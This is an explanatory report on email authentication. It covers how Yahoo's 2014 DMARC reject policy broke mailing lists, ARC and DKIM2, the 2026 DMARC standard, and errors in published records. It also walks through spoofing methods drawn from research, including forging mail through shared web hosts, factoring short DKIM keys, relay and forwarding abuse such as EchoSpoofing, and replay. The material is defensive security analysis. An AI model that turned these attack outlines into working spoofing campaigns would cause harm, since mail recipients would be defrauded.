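Forgers were sending mail under yahoo.com addresses from machines outside Yahoo. John Levine, who ran several mailing lists and later co-edited the DMARC standard of 2026, described the problem on his blog, Internet and e-mail policy and practice, in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014). As he understood it, criminals had been writing to Yahoo users while posing as Yahoo's administrators, and when Yahoo forced them off its own servers, they sent the same mail from elsewhere. Validity, an email company, adds that a criminal who stole a user's address book could write to the contacts in that user's name.

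Levine thought Yahoo could have dealt with the first abuse on its own, by having its own servers refuse outside mail that claimed to come from Yahoo. That would not have helped a Yahoo user's friends at Gmail or Comcast, because only their providers could refuse the forgeries addressed to them. DMARC gave Yahoo a way to ask those providers to do so.

Yahoo published its reasons a week after the change, in *An Update on our DMARC Policy to Protect Our Users* (Bonforte, 2014). Jeff Bonforte, the senior vice president in charge of Yahoo's mail service, wrote that email dated from a time when nobody locked their doors and now needed another lock. He reported that the forgers "were nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight, but gave no figures. He apologised for the legitimate mail that receivers were refusing, and called the harm regrettable and short-term. He estimated that the policy affected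 about 30,000 services that sent mail for Yahoo users, and said the changes they needed to make were not terribly difficult.

The policy could not block mail that criminals sent from Yahoo accounts, because Yahoo's servers signed it like any other mail. In *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, a discussion among network operators, Kulawiec (2014) called this outbound spam and phishing the largest abuse problem.

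### How one message costs a subscriber her place

Suppose that Carol, who has a Yahoo account, belongs to a choir with a mailing list at `lists.example`. Ana, whose mailbox is at another provider, subscribes too. Carol posts a note about a rehearsal, and the list's server transmits this to Ana's provider:

```
MAIL FROM:<choir-bounces@lists.example>
RCPT TO:<ana@mailbox.example>

DKIM-Signature: v=1; d=yahoo.com; h=from:to:subject:date; ...
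From: Carol <carol@yahoo.com>
To: choir@lists.example
Subject: [Choir] Rehearsal moved to Thursday

The hall is closed on Wednesday, so we will meet on Thursday.
--
To leave this list, write to choir-leave@lists.example
```

The trouble arises in this order:

1. Yahoo's server signs Carol's note and sends it to the list. At this point SPF and DKIM both pass for `yahoo.com`, and so does DMARC.
2. The list software puts "[Choir]" in the subject and adds the footer. It also replaces Carol's address in the envelope with the list's own, so that error reports go to the list. It leaves the From line alone.
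3. Ana's provider checks SPF for the domain in the envelope, `lists.example`. The check passes, but the domain doesn't align with `yahoo.com`. If the list had kept Carol's address in the envelope, SPF would have failed outright, because Yahoo's record does not include the choir's server.
4. The provider hashes the body and gets a value different from the one Yahoo signed, because of the footer. The altered subject would have broken the signature by itself. The list can add its own DKIM signature, but that one authenticates `lists.example` and doesn't align either.
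5. DMARC therefore fails. The provider finds `p=reject` in Yahoo's record and refuses the message.
6. The list software takes the refusal as a sign that Ana's address no longer works. After one such bounce or several, depending on its settings, it unsubscribes her.

Martijn Grooten followed a similar message in Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) and noted that it had long been best practice to unsubscribe addresses that bounce. Nobody in this chain has made a mistake, since the list software has worked this way for decades and Ana's provider did what Yahoo asked.

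Ana's provider also has no way to recognise the choir's message from these checks, because a forgery can produce the same results. Compare it with the criminal's altered copy of North Bank's statement notice:

| Check | Forged bank notice | Carol's message through the list |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | passes for `parcel-notices.example` | passes for `lists.example` |
| Original DKIM signature | fails, because the criminal changed the link | fails, because the list added a footer |
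| DKIM signature of the server that sent it | passes for `parcel-notices.example` | passes for `lists.example`, if the list signs |
| DMARC for the domain in the From line | fails | fails |

Engineers use the term "indirect mail" for legitimate mail that reaches its reader through an intermediary. It comes from mailing lists and from simple forwarding, such as when a graduate's old university address relays everything to her real mailbox. SPF usually fails for forwarded mail too, because the university's server is not on the original sender's list of authorized servers, but a DKIM signature generally survives if the forwarder doesn't change the text.

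### The bounces of April 2014

Levine noticed the change when a member of his church list posted from her yahoo.com account. Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself rejected the message, citing DMARC in their error messages. He warned the IETF the same day, in *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* (2014), that most mail from its own lists also failed DMARC.

Large providers refused mail from Levine's lists, although some engineers had argued before then that these providers knew which servers ran mailing lists and would exempt them. Levine had run the lists for years for his church, some folk dancers and an anti-spam group, had never sent spam from them, and had set up SPF and DKIM correctly. Other list managers told him they had the same problem.

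Miles Fidelman managed about two dozen lists for churches, parent-teacher organisations and neighbourhood groups, ranging from five members to about a thousand. Fidelman (2014) wrote in *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* that on almost all of his lists, roughly a third of the addresses began to bounce mail from Yahoo users. He at first suspected that Yahoo had taken him off its list of approved senders. He also believed that Gmail was not yet following Yahoo's policy, whereas Levine had seen refusals from Gmail. Each man knew only what happened on his own lists, and Gmail may have treated them differently.

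Others lost mail too, including, according to Validity, small businesses that used a Yahoo address but sent their mail through a hosting company. Yahoo's estimate of 30,000 affected services gives some idea of how widespread the problem was, but not of how many messages went missing or how many people lost their subscriptions.

### Yahoo's defenders and critics

Yahoo chose this policy deliberately. When a colleague said he thought Yahoo's setup was broken, Dave Crocker, the first-named editor of the DKIM standard, called it "an informed corporate choice" (Crocker, 2014, in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*). He believed that Yahoo, which had helped develop DMARC, fully understood what would happen, but he declined to say whether the choice was right. Elizabeth Zwicky of Yahoo, who later co-edited the 2015 DMARC document, acknowledged that "significant use cases are broken" (quoted in Fidelman, 2014,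 in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*).

*Yahoo Statement on DMARC policy* (2014), a post on the industry blog Word to the Wise, defends the step as painful but necessary. It credits Yahoo with acting on a problem that people had argued about for more than ten years, and adds that any provider that followed Yahoo would cause less damage because mailing lists were already adapting.

Yahoo's policy can also be defended on principle. When a list changes Carol's subject line and adds text to her message, the result is no longer exactly what she wrote, and Yahoo never signed it. On this view the list should put its own name in the From line. Bonforte asked for this when he told such services to describe their mail as "sent on behalf of" a Yahoo user. Grooten had more sympathy for the lists, which had followed the existing standards, but he thought Yahoo's way might prove better in the long run. Following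 the email consultant Al Iverson, he guessed that too few people used mailing lists for Yahoo to put them ahead of stopping the abuse.

Fidelman objected mainly to how it had happened. In April 2014 DMARC was still a draft proposal. A small group of people from very large companies had written it and, in his view, brushed aside the developers and operators of mailing lists, while its promoters presented it as a mature standard. One company could then leave thousands of volunteers to deal with the consequences of its decision. He compared it to a large network publishing corrupt routing data and refusing to clean up.

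### Rewriting the From line

List owners needed a fix within days. Levine suggested that they block posts from yahoo.com addresses, advise Yahoo users to open an account elsewhere, or change the list software. He changed his own lists to replace every yahoo.com address in the From line with "Address redacted".

More refined versions of this last repair became standard. Some lists now replace the author's address with the list's own, so that Carol's note arrives like this:

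```
From: Carol via Choir <choir@lists.example>
```

The domain in the From line now matches the one in the list's SPF record and signature, so the message passes DMARC. Other lists encode the author's address in a new one, such as `carol=yahoo.com@user.lists.example`, and forward replies to the author. In 2014, Word to the Wise proposed a similar scheme to commercial senders and warned that the forwarding addresses would attract spam. Herr and Levine write that all mailing list software has adopted such workarounds. They consider the workarounds far from ideal, but list operators have come to accept them as unavoidable.

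The repair restores delivery but loses the information DMARC exists to protect. Ana used to see `carol@yahoo.com`, which her provider could not verify, and now sees an address that it can verify but that belongs to the list. Carol's identity has moved to the display name or the part before the @ sign, neither of which DMARC checks, so Ana has to rely on the list to name the right author. She also gets used to seeing a familiar name next to an address that is not that person's, which is the same combination a forger uses when he writes from his own domain.

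### ARC and the question of which forwarders to believe

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to make rewriting unnecessary. The IETF published it in July 2019 as an experiment, in a specification by Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*. The list's server was in a position to check Carol's message before altering it, and at that moment everything passed. With ARC, it writes down what it found and signs the note. In shortened form, it adds three headers:

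```
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; lists.example;
    spf=pass; dkim=pass header.d=yahoo.com; dmarc=pass
ARC-Message-Signature: i=1; d=lists.example; bh=...; b=...
ARC-Seal: i=1; d=lists.example; cv=none; b=...
```

The first header records the results of the checks on arrival. The second is a signature on the altered message. The third, the seal, is a signature on the ARC headers themselves, and `cv=none` means there was no earlier chain to verify. If another forwarder handles the message, it adds a set numbered `i=2`, and so on. Ana's provider can verify the whole chain. The message still fails DMARC, but the provider may choose to deliver it because the list's headers record that Yahoo's signature was valid when Carol's note arrived.

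ARC's weakness is that anyone can write those three headers. The owner of `parcel-notices.example` can compose a message from scratch, state that it arrived with a valid signature from `yahoo.com`, and seal the statement with his own key. His chain is cryptographically as valid as the choir's. The provider therefore has to know which forwarders tell the truth, and ARC doesn't help with that.

*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026), a draft written for the IETF, concluded after about ten years of trials that the experiment had failed because "Signatures Are Not Trust". Receivers would have needed to keep a current reputation for thousands of intermediaries, and nobody managed to build such a system for the whole internet. Receivers that used ARC mostly kept lists of forwarders they always believed. This worked between organisations that knew each other, or among a single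 company's servers, but it left out the choir. It also gave attackers a reason to send their mail through a trusted forwarder. ARC also shows which intermediary handled a message but not what it changed, so Ana's provider could not tell an added footer from replaced text.

Adams and Levine asked the IETF to label ARC "Historic" and discourage new use, but ARC was still officially an experiment according to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), updated on 22 November. On 14 November, Barry Leiba, who chairs the working group, had proposed setting the retirement draft aside until the IETF finishes ARC's intended successor, with comments open until the end of the month. CaptainDNS's *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026) lists Gmail and Apple's iCloud among the mail services that still use ARC.

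### DKIM2: a record of what each handler changed

The intended successor is DKIM2, a new version of DKIM. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) set it out in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a draft whose ninth revision appeared on 1 November. They work for Yahoo, Google and the mail provider Fastmail.

In DKIM2, every system that forwards a message adds a signature, which also covers the envelope addresses used for that step. A system that alters the message must also attach a "recipe", instructions for restoring the previous version. The choir's list would record the original subject and which lines of the body to keep. Ana's provider would verify the list's signature on the message it received, apply the recipe to recover Carol's own text, and verify Yahoo's signature on that text. This would show that Yahoo had signed the note about the rehearsal and that `lists.example`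 had added the footer. The list could leave Carol's address in the From line, because Yahoo's signature on the first version matches it.

The envelope addresses help against replay, an attack in which someone resends a validly signed message to thousands of people the signer never meant it for. Under DKIM2, a receiver can compare the addresses in the latest signature with those the sending server just used.

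With DKIM2, Ana's provider can check whether Carol's message was genuine, whereas with ARC it had to take the list's word. But it still has to decide whether to accept the list's additions, which might be a footer or a link to a fraudulent site. Clayton and colleagues expect receivers to build reputations for systems that change messages, but no one has yet done that at scale for ARC. DKIM2 also works only if lists and forwarders install it. According to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026), no major mailbox provider supported it as of August 2026.

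### The 2026 standard on rejection

Neither repair was in general use, so Herr and Levine had to say in RFC 9989 who should publish `p=reject` and how receivers should handle it. They use the IETF's standard terms, in which MUST NOT is a prohibition and SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for good reason.

Domains whose users might post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish `p=reject`. An owner who still wants to should first publish `p=none` for at least a month, then `p=quarantine` for at least as long, and compare how the mail is affected. The owner should also keep users from posting to lists or warn them that they may have trouble there. A bank can easily meet these conditions for a domain that sends only automatic notices. The conditions are poorly suited to `yahoo.com` and to the US directive of 2017, which required `p=reject` on every agency domain, including those whose staff write ordinary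 mail.

In February 2024 one passage of the draft said that domains for general-purpose email MUST NOT use `p=reject`, while another said SHOULD NOT. Herr (2024), in *DMARCbis WGLC Significant(ish) Issue*, pointed out the contradiction to the working group and proposed the weaker SHOULD NOT. About twenty replies followed, and that wording prevailed.

The editors chose the stronger rule for receivers, which MUST NOT reject a message solely because of `p=reject` under both section 7.4 and section 8. Section 7.4 adds quarantine as the fallback for receivers that have no other evidence. (Section 5.4 still has SHOULD NOT, so the published text is not fully consistent.) If Ana's provider quarantines Carol's note instead of rejecting it, the provider has accepted the message, so the list gets no bounce and keeps Ana subscribed. She can still find the note in her spam folder.

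Herr and Levine write that few receivers do anything to protect indirect mail, that few organisations consider how their policies affect their users' list mail, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". Receivers still frequently reject list messages with an unmodified From line, so lists keep rewriting it.

Email security firms have interpreted the new text differently. Mimecast's *DMARC is now a Proposed IETF Standard* presents the rule as telling receivers to quarantine indirect mail instead of rejecting it. *DMARCbis Is Official* (Zacholska-Majer, 2026) reports that Herr has publicly corrected this reading, saying that the rule covers all incoming mail. The broader reading makes more practical sense, because a receiver that could reliably identify indirect mail would not have had the problem. According to EasyDMARC's *Forget DMARCbis. It’s just DMARC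 Now*, Herr also stresses that there is no "protocol police" to make receivers follow either a domain's policy or the standard.

The firms' advice to domain owners also differs. Check Point's *DMARC Enforcement Policy Guidance* now generally recommends `p=quarantine` for domains with human users, and no longer treats `p=reject` as the final goal for every domain. Proofpoint's *DMARC RFC 9989 Part 3* agrees that receivers need not reject mail because of the policy alone. It still guides customers towards `p=reject` once they have authenticated their legitimate mail, and Proofpoint sells services for that transition.

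In 2014 Yahoo asked receivers to refuse any message that failed the check. Twelve years later the standard calls for receivers to use their judgement, and some have much more information to go on than others. Gmail receives enough mail from yahoo.com addresses to know the domain's usual sending patterns well, and it may recognise the choir's server too. A small company that runs its own mail server may see only a few such messages a week. If it has no other evidence, under the standard it should quarantine every message that fails, so Carol's note goes into the same folder as the forgeries.

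## Errors in published SPF, DKIM and DMARC records

Mail that passes through a mailing list can fail DMARC even when every published record is correct. Errors in the records cause further problems. Some make a domain's legitimate mail fail its checks, while others authorise servers or keys that strangers can use to forge mail, which harms the people who receive it.

### The eleventh lookup

Six kinds of term count towards SPF's limit of ten DNS lookups: `include`, `a`, `mx`, `ptr`, `exists` and `redirect`. Plain address ranges and the final `all` do not count. Kitterman requires receivers to keep one count for the whole evaluation, so terms inside included records also count, at any depth of nesting. When the count passes ten, the receiver must stop and return a permanent error, which means the owner needs to repair the record.

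Suppose North Bank has taken on an office suite and a payroll company, and its record has grown to this:

```
mail.northbank.example.
    TXT "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.16/28 include:spf.mailhouse.example "
        "include:spf.office.example include:spf.payroll.example -all"
```

| Term | Lookups | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| `ip4:192.0.2.16/28` | 0 | 0 |
| `include:spf.mailhouse.example` | 1, plus 3 inside that record | 4 |
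| `include:spf.office.example` | 1, plus 2 inside | 7 |
| `include:spf.payroll.example` | 1, plus 2 inside | 10 |

The bank then hires a firm to survey its customers and adds `include:spf.survey.example` before `-all`. That is the eleventh lookup. Because receivers read from left to right and stop at the first match, the damage depends on who sends the message:

- The bank's own servers match the first term, so their mail still passes.
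- Mail from the three older contractors also passes, because the receiver finds their servers within ten lookups.
- The survey firm's invitations produce a permanent error.
- A forger's server matches nothing. The receiver used to reach `-all` and return a fail, but now it stops with a permanent error, which says nothing about whether the server was allowed.

An administrator who tests the new record with a message from the bank's own server will see nothing wrong. The bank can also exceed the limit without changing its record. If the mailing company had added one more nested `include` before the survey firm arrived, the last lookup for the payroll company would have become the eleventh, and some payslips would have failed.

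Receivers decide what to do with a message after a permanent SPF error. Under DMARC, the message has no SPF pass, so it needs an aligned DKIM signature. The survey firm's invitations therefore pass only if the firm signs them with the bank's domain; otherwise, the bank's `p=reject` policy applies to them. Microsoft's consumer service requires large senders to pass both SPF and DKIM, so it returns their mail even if the signature is good, with a notice that the domain "does not meet the required authentication level".

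Some receivers ignore the ten-lookup limit, which makes the error harder to diagnose. In *Improving Internet Security through Empirical and Qualitative Studies of Email and DNS*, Khan (2025) tested mail servers with a record that contained 50 includes. Of the 81,843 servers that looked up the record before receiving any message text, about 40% exceeded the limit, and 195 followed every include. So the same survey invitation could pass at one customer's provider and fail at another's. Khan suggests raising the limit to about 20, which several SPF programs already allow.

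### How often SPF records contain errors

Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025, first published in 2023) examined 12.8 million domains from the Tranco rankings of January to May 2023 in *Lazy Gatekeepers*. For each SPF record, their program followed every include, counted the lookups, and added up the authorised IPv4 addresses. They found SPF records on 56.5% of the domains, and 211,018 of those records (2.9%) had errors that could prevent a correct result.

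About 43% of the errors were references to an SPF record that the program could not find. Another 23% were records over the lookup limit, and 18% were syntax errors, such as `ipv4` for `ip4` or a space after a colon. Most of the rest were loops, in which a record includes itself. In 36,743 cases, the record was missing because the included domain did not exist. If that domain is available, a forger can register it and publish an SPF record that lists his own server. Every domain that still includes it then authorises that server to send its mail.

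Khan found a much higher share of records over the lookup limit, 6.5% of 55 million SPF records under .com, .net, .org and .se in March 2023. The difference is at least partly due to the samples, because Tranco ranks well-known sites, while Khan covered every domain under those four endings that accepted mail, including many small sites on cheap hosting.

Hosting companies caused most of these errors. Khan traced 83.7% of the records over the lookup limit to two includes, Hostgator's and Bluehost's. These required 10 and 13 lookups, and the customer's own `include` added one more, so records using either one exceeded the limit. Czybik and colleagues also counted 14 lookups for the record that Bluehost recommended, so customers who followed Bluehost's instructions exactly published a broken record.

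Many other owners had not removed services they no longer used. Khan could match includes to mail servers for 24,832 of the remaining domains. Of these, 81% authorised a service that did not match their current servers, and removing such services would have brought most of these domains within ten lookups. Some of these services may be newsletter companies that send mail but never receive it, so the true share is probably lower. An owner can also save lookups by copying a provider's addresses into the record, but then has to track every change to them. Of 1,324 domains that had copied Microsoft's addresses, 182 had missed an update.

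The problem predates these studies. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) scanned 251 million domains in 2021 for *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, a report for the European Commission, and found SPF records on 77 million. They counted 1,638,092 records with too many lookups and 691,746 domains with two or more SPF records. A company can easily end up with two if it follows a new service's instruction to "add an SPF record" instead of editing the old one. A second record is worse than an eleventh lookup because the receiver returns a permanent error without evaluating either record. This affects every message from the domain, including mail from the company's own servers.

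*The Coverage Gap* (2026) found email authentication problems at 766 (84%) of the 915 organisations that Chile designates as vital operators. This figure is not comparable with the error rates above because it counts domains that merely had a monitoring policy.

### Legitimate mail that failed

In August 2023, Microsoft mistakenly dropped the entry `include:spf.protection.outlook.com` from its SPF record for hotmail.com. Spam Resource's *Hotmail.com SPF issue on August 18th* (2023) compared the record with a copy from the previous month and with the record for outlook.com, both of which contained the entry. Without it, messages that Hotmail users sent through Microsoft's own servers failed SPF outright, because the record ended in `-all`.

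Users around the world reported that their mail landed in spam folders or never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Fixes Hotmail Delivery Failures After Misconfigured SPF DNS*, which quotes the news site BleepingComputer. Spam Resource expected few rejections because the messages still carried valid DKIM signatures, but some receivers evidently acted on SPF alone. Microsoft repaired the record within about a day. Neither account gives the number of lost messages.

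SPF can also fail when the record is correct but the receiver cannot look it up. emailexpert's *Microsoft’s Strict Auth Enforcement, DNS Issues & Workaround* reports that SPF failed at Microsoft 1–3% of the time for records with macros, which are placeholders that the receiver fills in separately for each message. For plain records that servers could store for a day, the rate was below 0.1%. The mailing company Mailkit blames Microsoft's DNS lookups and now resends the rejected messages after five minutes. Mailkit has an interest in blaming the receiver, but the difference between the rates suggests that complicated records fail more often even when they contain no mistakes.

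### Records that authorise other people's servers

Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of the domains with SPF records authorised more than 100,000 IP addresses, while about a third authorised fewer than 20. Only 9,994 domains exceeded 100,000 by listing large address ranges themselves, and the other 2.5 million did so by including other domains' records. For example, 2.46 million domains included Microsoft's record, which covered 491,520 addresses.

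A long list is not necessarily dangerous. If a provider prevents its customers from using each other's domains, half a million addresses may do no harm. The risk comes from servers that strangers can use too, as often happens in shared hosting, where one machine runs websites for many customers. Suppose a health insurer and a criminal rent web space from the same host:

1. The insurer follows the host's instructions and includes its SPF record, which lists the host's web servers.
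2. The criminal's website runs a short script that sends mail with the insurer's domain in both the envelope and the From line.
3. The receiver finds the server's address on the insurer's list, so SPF passes. The authenticated domain matches the From line, so DMARC passes as well, even if the insurer has `p=reject`.

SPF cannot distinguish the two customers because it checks only the sending machine's address. Czybik and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. They rented space from five hosts in Germany, France, Britain and the United States for about €30 in total, and sent forged messages to their own accounts. With four of the five hosts, they could send mail that passed SPF for other customers' domains, 26,095 in total, including those of banks, political parties and health insurers.

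One host accounted for 24,959 of these domains, and its record allowed 177,168 addresses. The records of the other three vulnerable hosts allowed only 514 to 3,074 addresses. The 34.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many domains a forger could use. It includes domains that allow well-guarded servers and misses those that rely on small hosts with weak controls. Hosts could prevent the attack by blocking direct outgoing mail connections from web space and by checking which domains each account may use. The insurer can do neither, but it can remove the host's servers from its own record if it doesn't send mail from them.

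The most permissive SPF records contain `+all`, which authorises every IP address on the internet. Bayer and colleagues found 200,362 domains whose records let any sender pass. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports that a botnet sent mail under about 20,000 domains with such records.

### Short, shared and old DKIM keys

If a domain owner publishes a DKIM record with an RSA key short enough to factor, forgers can sign email as that domain. In late 2024, Andreas Wulf's team factored a 512-bit key on a cloud server rented for about €8 and used the key to send a forged email. According to heise's *Emails*, the team had found DKIM keys at about 475,000 of a million popular domains that summer, and almost half of the keys had 1,024 bits or fewer.

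That figure combines keys that anyone can break cheaply with keys that just meet the minimum. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, points out that the DKIM standard requires at least 1,024 bits for keys in long-term use. SIDN, which runs the Dutch national domain, says in *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* that a later standard still permits 1,024-bit keys but advises against them. SIDN adds that the attack works only if the receiver accepts the short key.

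Most large receivers refuse signatures made with very short DKIM keys. *How widely supported are Ed25519 DKIM keys* (Misle, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Red Sift sent signed messages to 19 mailbox providers. Thirteen, including Gmail, Microsoft and Yahoo, refused signatures made with 512-bit keys, and six accepted them. All 19 accepted 4,096-bit RSA keys, so domain owners have little reason to keep short ones. Switching entirely to Ed25519, a newer type of signature with much shorter keys, would also be a mistake. Only nine of the providers could verify it, so legitimate mail to the other ten, including the three largest, would lose its DKIM pass.

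A long key is also unsafe if stolen. If a mailing company signs for all its customers with the same key, a thief who copies it can sign as any of them. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one remains useful. *KeyForge* (2019) cites an industry group's advice to replace them every six months but notes that owners often wait longer.

### Invalid DMARC records

Länge and colleagues examined the 625 invalid DMARC records among their 100,000 domains in April 2025. Their software stopped at the first error in each record:

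| First error | Records |
|---|---|
| Invalid reporting address, often without the required `mailto:` | 202 |
| Broken syntax, mostly spaces or commas where semicolons belong | 162 |
| Reporting address at a domain with no working mail server | 122 |
| Policy tag not directly after the version tag | 72 |
| Unknown tags, such as `prct` for `pct` | 27 |
| Invalid options for failure reports | 26 |
| Invalid policy, such as `quarantinei` or `reject/quarantine` | 11 |
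| No policy | 2 |
| Percentage that is not a number | 1 |

Invalid records make up only 1.1% of the DMARC records in the sample, far fewer than the valid records with a policy of "none". Owners rarely lose legitimate mail because of these errors, since a receiver that cannot read a policy has nothing to apply. But an owner may believe that receivers are rejecting forgeries when they are delivering them. Just over half of the errors are in the reporting address, so these owners also risk losing the reports that could reveal a problem.

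### Why the errors last

Czybik and colleagues emailed the owners of faulty SPF records, sending 111,951 messages that explained the problem and how to fix it. About 300 owners thanked them, and three called the messages spam. Two weeks later, 3.3% of the errors were gone. Lookup-limit errors proved the hardest to fix, with only 1.6% gone, compared with 5.7% of syntax errors.

The emails probably achieved even less than the 3.3% suggests. The researchers did not write to owners about includes that pointed to missing records, yet 2.9% of those errors also disappeared (by subtraction from their totals), compared with 3.6% of the errors they did report. The comparison is rough because some missing records may have returned without any action by the owner, but it suggests that most of the repairs would have happened anyway.

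A domain owner has a reason to investigate when invoices bounce, but not when an SPF record authorises too many servers, because all the legitimate mail still arrives and the people who receive forgeries seldom know that the record is to blame. DMARC reports could alert owners to the forgeries, but Khan found that only 49% of domains with a DMARC record asked for them. Of those, 70% had them sent to another domain, usually one run by a company that analyses them. That domain has to publish a record accepting the reports, so that nobody can flood a stranger with them. In 26% of these cases, the setup was faulty and the reports could not arrive.

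Even an owner who reads every report may miss an over-broad record. If the criminal on the shared host sends 500 messages as the insurer, the insurer's report lists 500 messages that passed SPF and DMARC, all from its own hosting company's server.

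## Fraudulent mail that passes the checks

Overly broad SPF records let strangers pass as the domain's owner, but criminals can also get mail past the checks when every published record is correct. They send it from domains they own or accounts they have taken over, route it through servers that receivers trust, or re-send a message that somebody else signed. Some send forgeries that fail the checks and rely on receivers that deliver them anyway.

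### Domains and accounts under the criminal's control

If the criminal controls the domain in the From line, DMARC has nothing to detect. Herr and Levine limit its direct use to "specific forms of exact-domain spoofing", and leave out lookalike domains and misleading display names. All four of these messages to Ana would pass:

| Method | From line | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike domain | `North Bank <alerts@northbamk.example>` | one letter of the domain |
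| Misleading display name | `North Bank <info@parcel-notices.example>` | the name in front of the address |
| Hijacked account | `Eva Lind <eva.lind@northbank.example>` | the person writing |
| Fraudster's own business | `Harbour Savings <offers@harbour-savings.example>` | the offer |

North Bank can register some lookalike domains itself, but there are too many to buy them all. Replacing a single letter of `northbank` gives 9 × 25 = 225 other names under one ending. This excludes swapped letters, added words such as "secure", and characters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

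A criminal who relies on the display name doesn't need a similar domain. Many mail programs on phones show only the display name until the reader taps it, so Ana may never see the domain that her provider checked.

A hijacked account is harder to spot. A criminal who has Eva Lind's password can send mail that the bank's own server signs. The address is correct, and he can reply within a real conversation about an invoice and change only the account number.

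A fraudster who runs his own business can pass the checks most easily, since he only has to publish correct records for a domain he owns. In 2004, when few legitimate companies used SPF, email security firms found that spammers were already publishing SPF records for their own domains. Criminals have since done much the same with code signing by putting valid signatures on malware.

### Forwarders and relays that receivers trust

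Many companies let a mail provider or filtering service send mail in their name. If an attacker can get a forged message into that provider's servers, the message may pass SPF or carry a valid signature for somebody else's domain.

Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Pass*, looked for such openings at 16 mail providers and four mailing list services. They opened accounts at each, set them to forward mail to accounts at the 16 providers, and sent genuine and forged messages. Their test domains had DMARC policies of `none`, `quarantine` and `reject`. They counted an attack as successful only if the forgery reached the inbox without a warning. Ten of the 16 providers let users forward mail to any address without its owner's consent, so an attacker could make a provider relay mail to a victim.

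They found four classes of attack:

| Weakness | Domains an attacker could forge | Who could receive the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| A provider forwarded outsiders' mail from servers that its customers list in their SPF records | domains that list one of six providers, including Outlook and iCloud | anyone |
| Receivers relaxed their checks for mail forwarded by well-known providers | domains with `p=none`, and at Gmail also `p=quarantine` | Gmail and Outlook users |
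| Zoho misread the ARC headers that a forwarder had added | any domain | Zoho users |
| A mailing list relayed a forged post, which then passed SPF for the list's domain | domains that host their own lists and have `p=none`; with the list service Gaggle, any domain | the list's subscribers |

The first weakness affected the most domains. The US State Department, for example, uses Microsoft for its mail, so it lists Microsoft's servers in the SPF record for `state.gov`. Microsoft normally prevents one customer from sending mail from another's domain, but it did not apply that control to forged mail that a user's account received from outside and then forwarded. The forwarded message passed SPF with alignment, so the department's `p=reject` policy did not block it. This weakness exposed 32% of US `.gov` domains and more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains.

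Czybik and colleagues showed that shared web hosts cause the same problem, but here it arose at some of the world's largest mail companies. Liu and colleagues took up the subject partly because someone had already used one of these methods to send phishing mail through a mailing list at their own institution.

By the time the study appeared, Gmail, Zoho, Hushmail and Freemail had fixed the problems the team reported. Microsoft had started rejecting forgeries of domains with `p=reject`. Apple's iCloud had stopped forwarding mail that failed DMARC, except for domains with `p=none`, and Gaggle said it would start enforcing DMARC. Mail2World tried spam filters but remained vulnerable. Runbox did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability and thought it enough to monitor accounts after complaints.

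Runbox's answer reflects the incentives: a provider that forwards a forgery suffers little from it, and the recipient, who may use another provider, cannot change the forwarder's settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers get consent from the destination address or stop forwarding forged mail. They also want receivers to obey `p=reject` instead of putting failing mail in the spam folder, but the 2026 standard forbids rejecting mail based on the policy alone. A forwarder can follow the standard and still protect others by keeping failing mail in the first mailbox instead of forwarding it, as Hushmail now does. This again blocks some legitimate indirect mail. A choir member who forwards her mail from Hushmail would not receive Carol's note at her other address if the list had left the From line unchanged.

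#### EchoSpoofing

In 2024 criminals exploited a similar weakness at Proofpoint on a very large scale. Proofpoint filters email for 87 of the 100 largest US companies, according to *EchoSpoofing*, the Guardio Labs report that made the campaign public. Many of these customers send their outgoing mail through Proofpoint's servers, which add each customer's DKIM signature.

Customers that used Microsoft 365 could tick an option to let Proofpoint accept messages from it. The option let in messages from every Microsoft 365 account, not just the customer's own. ITPro's *A flaw in Proofpoint’s anti-phishing platform allowed a hacker to send millions* quotes Proofpoint's explanation that the feature allowed relaying "without specifying which M365 tenants to allow", where a tenant is one organisation's account. The attackers sent forgeries through Microsoft 365 accounts they controlled, and Proofpoint's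 servers handled them as the customer's outgoing mail.

Recipients got validly signed messages from genuine addresses at Disney, IBM, Nike, Best Buy and Coca-Cola. In one case Gmail displayed Disney's logo beside a fake notice about a Disney+ account. The link led to a quiz and then to a payment page that signed people up for recurring charges disclosed in tiny print. Disney's DMARC policy was `none`, but `reject` would not have helped because the messages passed DMARC.

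Guardio Labs estimates that the attackers sent an average of 3 million such messages a day from about January 2024, with peaks of up to 14 million. At that average, they would have sent roughly 450 million over five months. The estimate is based on the company's own data and does not cover how many people paid.

Proofpoint noticed the activity in late March and began warning customers. Guardio contacted Proofpoint in May, and by early June the attackers were using up their reserve domains. Customers could have blocked the abuse from the start by writing their own rules, but Guardio found that most were unaware of the problem. Proofpoint then changed the setup screen so that customers name the Microsoft 365 accounts they approve. It had also reported the attackers' accounts to Microsoft, but they stayed active for more than seven months.

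A smaller case in 2025 ended faster. Sophos, another security company, found that attackers had opened trial accounts for its email service to get around its controls on impersonation. They began sending large quantities of mail on 13 April. Sophos had shut down the accounts by 17 April, and on 19 April it barred new trial accounts from sending mail out unless a partner or reseller managed them.

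### Genuine messages sent again

A DKIM signature doesn't cover the envelope, so it remains valid whoever delivers the message and whoever receives it. Forwarded mail depends on this to pass DMARC, and replay attacks exploit it. An attacker obtains one signed message and re-sends copies of it, which all pass because of the original signature.

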